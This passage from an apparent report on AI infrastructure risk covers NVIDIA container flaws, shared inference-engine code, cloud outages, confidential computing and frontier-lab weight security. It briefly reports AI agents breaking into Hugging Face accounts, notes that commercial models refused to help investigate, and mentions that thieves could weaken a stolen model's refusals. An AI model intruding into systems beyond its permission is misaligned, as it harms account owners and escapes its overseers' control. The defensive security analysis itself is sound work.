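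The damage was small partly because of the agents' goals. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it requested a simulation instead of the real action. An attacker trying to spread altered models would have had no reason to hold back in this way. It remains unclear whether the agents gained enough access to replace models beyond those in the 14 accounts.

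## Software shared by inference providers: the NVIDIA container flaw

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got in through a system that opened files from strangers. Inference providers go further and run strangers' programs, often several customers' programs on one machine. In July 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA software that competing clouds all used. The flaw could have let one customer take over a shared machine and copy the other customers' data and models. There is no public record of an attack through it, but in December 2026 a South Korean cloud company disclosed a break-in that began with a flaw in another NVIDIA product.

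### How customers share a machine

Suppose the travel company has tuned an open model to sort its emails and pays an inference provider to run it. The model needs a GPU for about two hours a day. At $4 an hour, that costs $8 a day, while reserving the GPU all day would cost $96. The provider therefore fills the other 22 hours, and the rest of the server, with work for other customers.

The cheapest way to keep customers apart is to run each one's programs in a container. A container has its own files and settings, and the programs inside normally can't see anything outside it. But all the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and divides the machine's hardware among them.

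Engineers call such a barrier an isolation boundary. It should stop each customer, even one running malicious programs, from reading or changing anything that belongs to someone else. Encrypting stored files can't replace it, because the server has to decrypt a model to run it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), prompts, replies and weights are normally unencrypted in the server's memory during inference. The provider can read them there, and so can another customer who gains enough control of the machine.

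### Three providers in 2024

TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a year-long project in which researchers got past these boundaries at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, the AI service of the German software company SAP. At Replicate, which runs models for developers, they could have read every customer's prompts and results, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* reports that SAP had fixed its flaws by May 2024.

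Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that AI services are unusually prone to this problem because letting customers run their own models amounts to letting them run any code. An ordinary web service gives its users far less freedom. Still, an attacker would have had to break into each of the three services separately. A flaw in a component they all used could remove that obstacle.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

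A container can't normally use the GPUs of the machine it runs on. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives it access, and needs high privileges on the machine to do so. Rival clouds had good reason to use the same toolkit, because nearly all of them rent out NVIDIA's chips and would have to keep any version of their own working as NVIDIA changed its products. Amazon, which also designs its own AI chips, distributes the toolkit to its cloud customers and issued its own notice of the 2025 flaw, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025).

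In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe testing an earlier flaw in the toolkit on two competing providers. At Replicate they reached a central database, through which they could have read customers' prompts and results or interfered with them. At DigitalOcean they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which could have given them access to customers' models, source code and secrets. The same flaw got them into both companies, but the potential harm depended on what each had left accessible from a single machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

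The same research team then found another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, and won $30,000 for demonstrating it at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA received the report on 17 May 2025 and published a security bulletin on 15 July. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious customer could have taken full control of a shared machine, then stolen or altered the data and models of everyone else on it.

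Wiz, which sells cloud security products, called the flaw a "systemic risk" that could affect thousands of organisations. That figure describes possible exposure, not victims. The real exposure depended on how each cloud provider separated its customers. If a provider ran each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escaped from a container would still have been inside their own virtual machine. Outsiders can't easily tell which providers had done this.

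NVIDIA fixed the flaw for all operators in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, but each operator had to install the update. Customers renting a managed service had to wait for their provider to install it, since the vulnerable software was on the provider's systems.

Limited evidence suggests that attackers have not exploited the flaw. Its public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that rated the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, the day after the researchers published their findings, and it was still in the record after an update in February 2026. Victims of an attack on a shared machine could also find it hard to notice, because the provider holds most of the records that would reveal it.

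### One piece of code in several inference engines

A provider also needs an inference engine, the program that loads a model onto the GPUs and uses it to answer requests. Several organisations develop competing engines, so a company might expect providers that use different engines to have different weaknesses.

In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) found that this could be wrong. In 2024 his team at Oligo, the company that uncovered the attacks on Ray clusters, found an unsafe way of handling incoming messages in Meta's Llama Stack. They later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes whole files. The affected file in SGLang began with the note "Adapted from vLLM". An attacker who could send messages to a vulnerable engine might have been able to run programs on its machines and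 steal models or secrets.

Meta fixed its software in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA fixed theirs in May 2025, and Modular followed in June. By November 2025, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. SGLang's list of adopters included xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS, though a company on the list may have used it only for experiments or on a well-protected network. Lumelsky also found thousands of internet-exposed endpoints using the same messaging software, but only some clearly belonged to working inference servers. His team demonstrated attacks on two of the engines and reported no thefts.

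Copied code is harder to manage than a shared component like NVIDIA's toolkit. A company can search its installed packages for the toolkit by name, but copied code has no name to search for. Fixing the original also doesn't fix the copies.

Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose that the travel company uses two providers with different engines, and that attackers have a 4% chance each year of breaking into each engine. If the risks are independent, the chance that both fall in the same year is:

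$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$$

That is 0.16%. But if half of each engine's risk comes from shared code, the chance is about 2%, roughly 13 times as high.

### The break-in at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud operates South Korea's National AI Data Center in the city of Gwangju. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud disclosed that an attacker had entered the data center through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver, the software an operating system uses to control the chip.

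According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), the first known intrusion was on 29 November. The flaw gave the attacker access to a container. Investigators later found malware on some hypervisors, and customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system. NHN Cloud has not said how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, or how many customers the breach affected. By 7 December nobody had confirmed a leak of personal data. The company has replaced credentials and is notifying affected customers individually.

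The break-in shows that attackers will target shared AI machines through NVIDIA's software, but NHN Cloud has not connected it to the Container Toolkit, so it is not evidence that anyone used the 2025 flaw. The malware on the hypervisors is the most worrying part, because someone who controls a hypervisor can usually read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers, but in this case they may have protected customers no better.

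### What could happen to a customer's weights

Many customers of inference providers use a published model or rent a frontier lab's model by the request, so they have no secret weights to lose and their prompts are the greater concern. The travel company's email sorter isn't worth much to a thief, since a competent engineer could tune a similar one. But a start-up whose whole product is a model it trained itself could lose its main advantage in one theft. None of the cases described here includes a confirmed theft of a customer's weights.

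Customers can also endanger their own models. *ModeLeak*, a study by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes how this could happen on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. If a customer unknowingly deployed a malicious model from a public site, that model could copy the customer's other models and adapters, which are small files that record how a company has tuned a larger model. A boundary between customers would not have prevented this, because all the models belonged to the same customer.

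A second provider keeps the service running when the first one fails, but it also gives thieves another place to look. With the 4% figure used above, uploading private weights to two providers raises the yearly chance of theft from 4% to nearly 8% if the risks are independent:

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$$

If the engines share half their risk, the figure is about 6%. The second provider is therefore a worse backup when the two share code, but it also adds less to the risk of theft. A company with valuable weights might do better to keep them at one well-defended provider and use an open model elsewhere as an emergency substitute.

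Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, but about 31 hours at ten megabits per second. A server that only answers text requests could often work within the lower limit because text replies are so much smaller. KBY Technologies similarly advises operators to restrict outgoing connections from GPU machines. The limit only works if the intruder doesn't control the equipment that enforces it, and it offers little protection for an adapter, since a 200-megabyte one can be copied in under three minutes at ten megabits per second.

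### Virtual machines and dedicated hardware

Wiz recommends that providers add at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as a virtual machine for each customer. This is good advice even though virtual machines have flaws too, because an attacker then needs a way through each barrier, unless one flaw opens both. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in live systems at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Researchers took full control of the host only in laboratory tests.

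Software barriers also depend on the hardware beneath them. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a GPU memory weakness that researchers used to gain full control of the host computer. They demonstrated the attack on a workstation card, so the result doesn't show that the data-centre chips most large providers use have the same weakness.

A customer can avoid sharing hardware with other customers by renting a whole machine. For the travel company's one GPU, the extra $88 a day would come to about $32,000 a year, and more if the provider rents only complete servers. That is too much to spend on sorting email but may be cheap for a company whose value lies in its model. A dedicated machine still depends on the provider's control systems, so it would offer little protection if an intruder got credentials for a whole cluster, as the researchers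 did at DigitalOcean.

### Confidential computing

Both arrangements require the customer to trust the provider. Confidential computing tries to reduce the need for that trust with hardware that keeps data encrypted while a program works on it. The processor sets aside a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read, and recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection to models running on them.

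A customer could upload its weights in encrypted form and keep the key. Before releasing the key, it would ask the server for an attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and is running the expected software. If the customer can verify the statement, it would send the key to the protected area, where the weights would be decrypted. Another customer who took over the host through a flaw like the one in NVIDIA's toolkit should find only scrambled data.

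*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. For valuable weights, accepting this slowdown costs far less than renting a machine that sits idle most of the day.

But confidential computing creates a point of concentration, because customers of many clouds rely on the same few chipmakers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that protection on NVIDIA's H100 depends on a trusted Intel or AMD processor beside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outside researchers may take longer to find its flaws.

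Researchers have found several flaws in the processors' security protections. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, which defeated protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reports that another team used equipment costing less than $200 to read the memory of a protected virtual machine and alter the measurement used in attestation, so that an attacker's machine could pass as a trusted one.

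Both attacks require control of the server's software and physical access to the machine, so confidential computing remains useful against other customers and remote intruders. It protects less well against a dishonest data centre employee or a government that seizes the server, though it was supposed to keep them out too, since its makers promise privacy even from the cloud provider.

Attestation has a weakness that attackers can exploit without touching the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected real products, including the system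 Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

Encryption also cannot protect a model from the program that runs it. An inference engine inside the protected area has to read the weights, so a flaw in the engine, such as the one that developers copied between projects, could still let an attacker steal them. A company that pays for confidential computing should also ask which engine its provider uses and how quickly the provider installs security fixes.

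## Outages that stopped several AI services at once

Isolation and encryption protect a customer's data, but they don't keep a service running when a supplier fails. A fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 and another at Cloudflare in November each disrupted ChatGPT and other AI services, although neither fault was in an AI model. In September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Each time, most users had their services back within a day.

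### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. To connect to DynamoDB, software looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three copies of a program keep these addresses up to date. Each copy runs in a separate location so the others can continue if one fails.

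AWS ran several copies of the software that updated DynamoDB's address to prevent outages, but an outage began late on 19 October, Pacific time, when two of them interfered with each other. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, another copy had installed a more recent list. The slow copy overwrote that list with its old one, which the faster copy then deleted in a routine clean-up. This left DynamoDB with no address in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and the software could not repair the entry by itself.

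The trouble began at 11:48 pm. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but by then the fault had spread to the system that starts new servers. That system has to check in with AWS's physical machines every few minutes, and the checks depend on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the system lost contact with many machines. It then tried to register them all again at once, which took so long that the attempts expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers did not resolve it until 5:28 am.

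New servers could then start, but AWS fell behind in connecting them to the network. The system that tests load balancers, which spread traffic among servers, had begun using some of these half-connected machines. It marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. At 9:36 am engineers turned off this automatic removal to keep working equipment in use.

AWS recovered at 2:20 pm, about 14 and a half hours after the outage began, though a few databases took until the next morning. More than four-fifths of the outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault. Servers already running kept working, so the outage was probably harder on services that start new machines throughout the day to match demand.

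Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) reported disruption at the companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. AWS had problems for 14 and a half hours, but either service may have recovered much sooner.

Keeping servers in another region did not fully protect customers. Some could not log in to AWS's control page from other regions, and for almost three hours nobody could open a support case. AWS had moved its support site to another region as planned, but a program that looks up customers' accounts sent the site invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

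### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's main business is carrying web traffic. It stores copies of websites near their visitors and filters out malicious requests. It serves about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). When Cloudflare fails, a chatbot's users may see only an error page even though its GPUs are still working.

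Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in one of its databases. Every five minutes, Cloudflare produces a file for recognising automated visitors and sends it to every machine in its network. The database change filled the file with duplicate entries. Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 entries and could accept up to 200, but the new file had more, so the software crashed.

At first only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and some engineers became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down too. Cloudflare replaced the file just before 14:30 UTC, a little over three hours after the first failures, and restored the last services at 17:06.

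Some customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the software rated every visitor as a bot. Websites that block bots may therefore have turned real people away. An ordinary availability monitor might have missed this, just as it might miss the silent degradation Shelby describes.

The failure also made it harder for customers to work around it. Most could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, where they would normally change how traffic reaches their sites, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. TechRepublic's *Cloudflare Outage Hits Major Websites* reported that some people could not reach Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages and also relied on Cloudflare.

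OpenAI blamed an outside supplier on its status page for problems with services including ChatGPT and the video app Sora. The evidence that Claude was also affected is a little weaker and comes mostly from users. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed Claude and Character AI among the services with a rise in complaints on Downdetector. If those complaints were accurate, a company that used ChatGPT and kept Claude as its backup could have lost both at once, without knowing that they shared a supplier.

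### Three chatbots on one morning in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. This was probably the year's most serious disruption at the major model providers, because many customers lost both their usual service and an obvious alternative.

According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from 7:43 to 8:17 am Pacific time. OpenAI later recorded more errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that affected Claude's website, its coding tool and the API that connects other companies' software to the model. The problem ended by 9:16 am. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had failed. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* put Grok's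 outage at three hours and 37 minutes. Some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a wider problem.

SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", other companies that rent its computers (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of them. According to ITPro, it had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. A failure at a competitor's data centre may therefore have caused Claude's outage. But Anthropic did not name the infrastructure that caused it, and none of the companies has linked the incidents.

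OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's outage to a routing error. Users on X suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, which is possible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Each company also had outages of its own in 2026. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records 35 minutes on 4 February when the chat site, the developer console, the API and Claude Code all had problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counts four incidents in four days at OpenAI in late July. In one July outage, OpenAI lost a regional copy of the database that identifies users, according to a summary by ilert, which sells incident-management software. The failure left the remaining systems with less capacity and disrupted ChatGPT, Codex, voice conversations and file handling.

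### How reliable model providers are

Most public reliability figures come from the providers' own status pages. Pingoru, a commercial tracking service, collects the notices posted there. Its *OpenAI Outage History* gives the following figures for all of OpenAI's products in 2026, though the October data is incomplete.

| Month | Incidents | Share of hours with an incident open |
|---|---|---|
| April | 31 | 15% |
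| May | 30 | 33% |
| June | 31 | 57% |
| July | 36 | 60% |
| August | 22 | 9% |
| September | 40 | 17% |
| October | 37 | 36% |

An incident was open for about a third of the period, but this does not mean that OpenAI was down for a third of the time. An incident may affect a single feature or a small share of requests, and it stays open until OpenAI's staff close the notice. The number of incidents fell by about two-fifths from July to August, while the hours with an open incident fell by 85%. A few notices that stayed open for days could explain much of the difference. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because the monthly counts add up to 227 but the same page gives a total of 292.

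For downtime, Pingoru's *ChatGPT Outage History* reports 144 outages since 28 January 2026, with a total of 17 hours and 39 minutes. If the count ran until 6 October, when the latest listed outage ended, it covered about 6,024 hours, and ChatGPT's availability was:

$$1 - \frac{17.65}{6{,}024} \approx 0.997$$

That is 99.7%, slightly better than the 99.5% assumed for a provider in the travel company's example. But the true figure could be lower. The latest outage alone lasted seven hours, which would leave the other 143 an average of less than five minutes each. Pingoru probably gives minor incidents little weight in the total, but an incident that OpenAI called minor could still have meant seven hours of downtime for a customer who needed the affected feature.

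These figures can't show whether OpenAI is less reliable than its competitors. A company that reports every small fault will look worse than one that reports only large failures. Sending every provider the same requests every few minutes and counting how many succeed would give a fairer comparison.

### What market shares measure

Trout and colleagues report that three model developers account for over 80% of deployments, but this figure comes from another source and is only one estimate. A deployment might be a small experiment or a system that handles a bank's customer calls, so the figure doesn't measure the three companies' share of requests or spending.

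In October 2025, Retail Banker International estimated that AWS had up to 30% of the world cloud market, Microsoft Azure about 20% and Google Cloud 13%. Such shares are normally based on revenue. Together they come to about 63%, close to Trout and his colleagues' estimate for the cloud capacity behind AI agents.

Cloud providers share a dependence on NVIDIA's chips, but a halt in supply would harm them more slowly than a flaw in NVIDIA's software would. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and customers would notice mainly when they wanted to expand or replace broken machines.

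Market shares don't reliably show which failures will spread. Cloudflare appears in neither the model figures nor the cloud figures, yet its failure disrupted chatbots from competing developers. AWS's 30% share doesn't show how many customers depend on Northern Virginia. Anthropic and SpaceXAI look like independent suppliers when their shares are compared, although one rents a data centre from the other. To find shared dependence, a customer has to ask each supplier which clouds, networks and login systems it uses.

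### Whether switching to another provider works

The usual advice is to keep a second model provider and switch to it when the first one fails. Trout and his colleagues say most application developers do this. It protects well against a short fault at one provider, such as Anthropic's 35-minute outage in February. But the backup may not work when it is needed, especially if many other companies need theirs at the same time.

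Suppose that the largest provider serves 40 of every 100 AI requests and its competitors serve the other 60. If it fails and all its customers switch, the competitors suddenly have to serve two-thirds more requests than usual. If they can handle only a fifth more, they can take 12 of the 40 displaced requests:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 60}{40} = 0.3$$

Either seven in ten of the displaced requests would go unanswered, or the competitors' own customers would get slower service. The figures are invented, but a company could easily miss this problem if it tests its backup on a quiet afternoon, when no other company is switching to its own.

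Surges in load caused trouble in both of the 2025 outages. AWS's server system stalled when it tried to register its machines again. Cloudflare's dashboard failed a second time when customers rushed to log in after the main repair, and automatic retries made the surge worse. OpenAI's July outage suggests that a large provider may not have enough spare capacity to cover the loss of part of its own system, let alone to absorb a competitor's customers.

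Competition for computers makes it harder to keep spare capacity. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either company could cancel, and said SpaceX might need the computers back if capacity became scarce. In a long shortage, Anthropic could lose computers to a competitor just as more customers were turning to Claude.

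Even with enough capacity, the backup model may not do the same job. It may interpret a refund policy differently, for example, and a gateway can't fix that. Hugging Face had a similar problem when commercial models refused to do much of the work of investigating its break-in. An agent might also be halfway through a task when its provider fails. If the first model has already issued a refund and the backup has no record of it, the customer may be refunded twice. A company should test its backup on real past cases and keep a record of completed steps outside the model.

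A backup provider also needs to avoid the first provider's suppliers. During the Cloudflare outage, switching from ChatGPT to Claude might not have helped people who used them on their websites. If the Memphis failure caused both the Grok and Claude outages on 3 September, Claude was a poor backup for Grok that day for the same reason. The gateway is another shared component, and a provider's errors can contribute to its failure, as happened to one of LiteLLM's customers in September.

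Another option is to buy the same model through a second supplier. A company that used Anthropic's API might be able to keep using Claude through AWS's Bedrock service if Anthropic's login system failed. The company would avoid most of the differences that come with switching models, but it wouldn't be protected from a fault in Claude itself. It would also need to check that its usual route to Claude didn't run through AWS too.

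For many uses, waiting is a better plan than paying for a tested backup. The travel company could hold refund emails for four hours and ask staff to answer the urgent ones. A backup makes more sense for a hospital that uses AI to sort urgent messages, but the hospital should also have people who can sort them without AI.

### The harm so far

The three main disruptions lasted 14 and a half hours at AWS, just under six at Cloudflare, and more than three and a half at Grok. The worst documented effects came from the failure of ordinary software that used the same suppliers as the AI services, not from the loss of AI.

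During the AWS outage, the finance apps Coinbase, Robinhood and Venmo reported disruptions. STV News' *Amazon web services return after global outage* describes a rise in complaints about the UK tax authority and several banks, including nearly 7,000 reports about Lloyds at 9:31 am. In Australia, ANZ bank customers had trouble on and off for much of the day. According to OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025), Cloudflare's November outage affected public transport systems, the credit-rating company Moody's and, again, Coinbase. A complaint on Downdetector shows that someone had trouble, but not that they lost money or missed an important payment.

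A larger outage in November 2026 better illustrates how public services suffer when a common supplier is down for longer. It stopped Microsoft's Exchange Online, which stores email and calendars for organisations in more than 70 countries. Some features of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot also failed because they needed data from users' inboxes. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that courts postponed cases and that a British pharmacy association warned of slower prescriptions. Hospitals and schools also had problems. The outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

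Haranas also describes a power failure at one of Google's London data centres in October 2026. An underground cable failed, and a misconfigured controller contributed to the outage that followed. Banks, courts and hospitals lost some services for about six hours. Haranas and Deutscher describe delays and lost business, but no injuries or deaths.

None of these outages was catastrophic in the sense used in this report. They were large and affected many organisations, but most of the damage stopped growing once service returned.

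The financial cost is hard to estimate. Haranas cites a forecast by New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software, which puts the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour for one business. At that rate, the number of businesses that would have to stop for a full day to cause $100 billion in damage is:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}850{,}000 \times 24} \approx 2{,}250$$

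Far more than 2,250 organisations use Exchange Online, but the Microsoft resellers Haranas quotes spoke of millions of dollars in losses, not billions. New Relic's average probably fits large companies whose main business stops completely. Most companies can get through a day without email, and probably still without AI. The damage from an AI outage could come much closer to $100 billion if several thousand large companies became unable to sell or deliver anything without a model.

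### What would make a longer outage worse

Engineers ended the AWS and Cloudflare outages within a day because the equipment was intact. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas reports that water used to suppress fires caused more damage, that more drone activity disrupted the sites weeks later, and that customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres.

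If an AI data centre were destroyed, its customers might have nowhere to move. SpaceX said it built Colossus 1 in 122 days, faster than the industry average, so even a quick replacement could take four months. If the lost site held a large share of a provider's GPUs, the provider would have to ration access until the replacement was ready, and its competitors might have little capacity to spare.

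A longer outage would also be more harmful if companies no longer had staff who could do the work. Suppose the travel company's agent answers 1,000 emails a day and its remaining employees can answer 100. After a four-hour outage, they could clear the most urgent cases by evening. After two weeks, more than 12,000 emails would be waiting, and some customers would have missed their flights. Hospitals and benefits offices would face the same problem, with much more serious consequences. Regular practice without the AI would help staff keep some of these skills, but work would be slower on those days.

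Repairs could also take longer if engineers depended on the services they were trying to fix. The September 2026 outages disrupted both Codex and Claude Code, so a programmer who used one and kept the other as a backup may have had neither. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping its repair instructions, login system and a usable coding model on computers separate from those that run its services.

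Many businesses would also have to pay for the damage themselves. Trout and his colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. This protects insurers from ruin, but a small company might not survive losing two weeks of income, even if it could manage that long without its AI agent.

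## Model weights at the frontier labs

A lab can repair an outage, but it can't undo the theft of its model's weights. By early December 2026, no lab or government had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading lab's current weights. But that month the Financial Times described security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels, which is too low to reliably stop skilled government hackers.

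### What the lab can no longer control

A lab can't revoke stolen weights as it would a stolen access key, and the thief can pass on copies that work as well as the original.

Much of what makes a model safe to sell may lie outside its weights. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was a large advance in finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to invited organisations. Claude Fable 5, which it sold more widely, had identical weights, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The two differed in that Fable 5 ran behind a broader set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have had Mythos 5.

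Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a stolen copy would keep that training. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) therefore warns that a thief could run a model without some of its safeguards, rather than without any. But a thief could weaken the model's refusals with further training, and the lab couldn't prevent it.

The lab would also see none of the requests sent to a stolen copy, so it would not know how people were using the model. In a threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cyber operations in which attackers used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It disrupted the activity in each case, strengthened its safeguards and shared what it had learned with authorities where appropriate. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, because each one looks harmless by itself. This is one reason Anthropic was moving towards keeping data from its most capable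 models for 30 days.

### What a thief still needs

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies two things that a thief with the weights would still need: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is hard to keep secret because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

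Running a model costs far less than creating one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. However, running a large model at all requires many GPUs. A government or a large company could manage this easily. A small criminal group might struggle, and might try to sell the weights instead.

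The money a thief saves by stealing a particular model shrinks as training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, say that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the share of the original computing power that a competitor would need after $t$ months would be:

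$$2^{-t/8}$$

The computing needed to match a model falls by half after eight months and to an eighth after two years. At constant computing prices, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost just under $10 million to match two years later. By then, a company would gain much less from stealing the model to avoid the cost of training.

The danger from misuse doesn't fall in the same way, because an old stolen copy can still help with any harmful task it could do on the day of the theft. How much harm it can do depends on what defenders have done since. Software companies can fix the flaws that a stolen model might find, but protecting people against a new disease takes longer.

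A competitor that stole the weights could also learn from them before they became outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them. The competitor could also train other models on the stolen model's answers without having to hide this from the original developer.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 framework describes how strong a lab's defences would have to be to stop different attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials. They identified 38 routes to a lab's weights, most of which had evidence of use in real attacks on other digital systems, and grouped them into nine categories:

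- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as recruiting or coercing an employee

The framework defines five security levels (SLs). RAND describes each level's attacker partly by the people, time and money behind one operation.

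| Level | Attacks that the lab should probably stop | Approximate effort behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
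| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same government could carry out an attack at either of the top two levels. A lab at SL4 might withstand that government's routine spying but lose its weights if the government made stealing them a top priority. The level a lab needs can therefore rise because its model has become more valuable, even if its own systems haven't changed.

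A lab also has to defend every route to the weights at once, because excellent network security is little help if an employee can walk out with them on a disk.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this claim to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

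Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Without that access, an assessor could miss strong defences that the company doesn't advertise, but could just as easily miss weaknesses.

The labs' exact security level is uncertain, but there is better evidence that they can't reliably keep out a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staffer at the White House who has examined how both companies protect their systems, told the Financial Times that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier judged security at frontier AI companies broadly equivalent to SL3.

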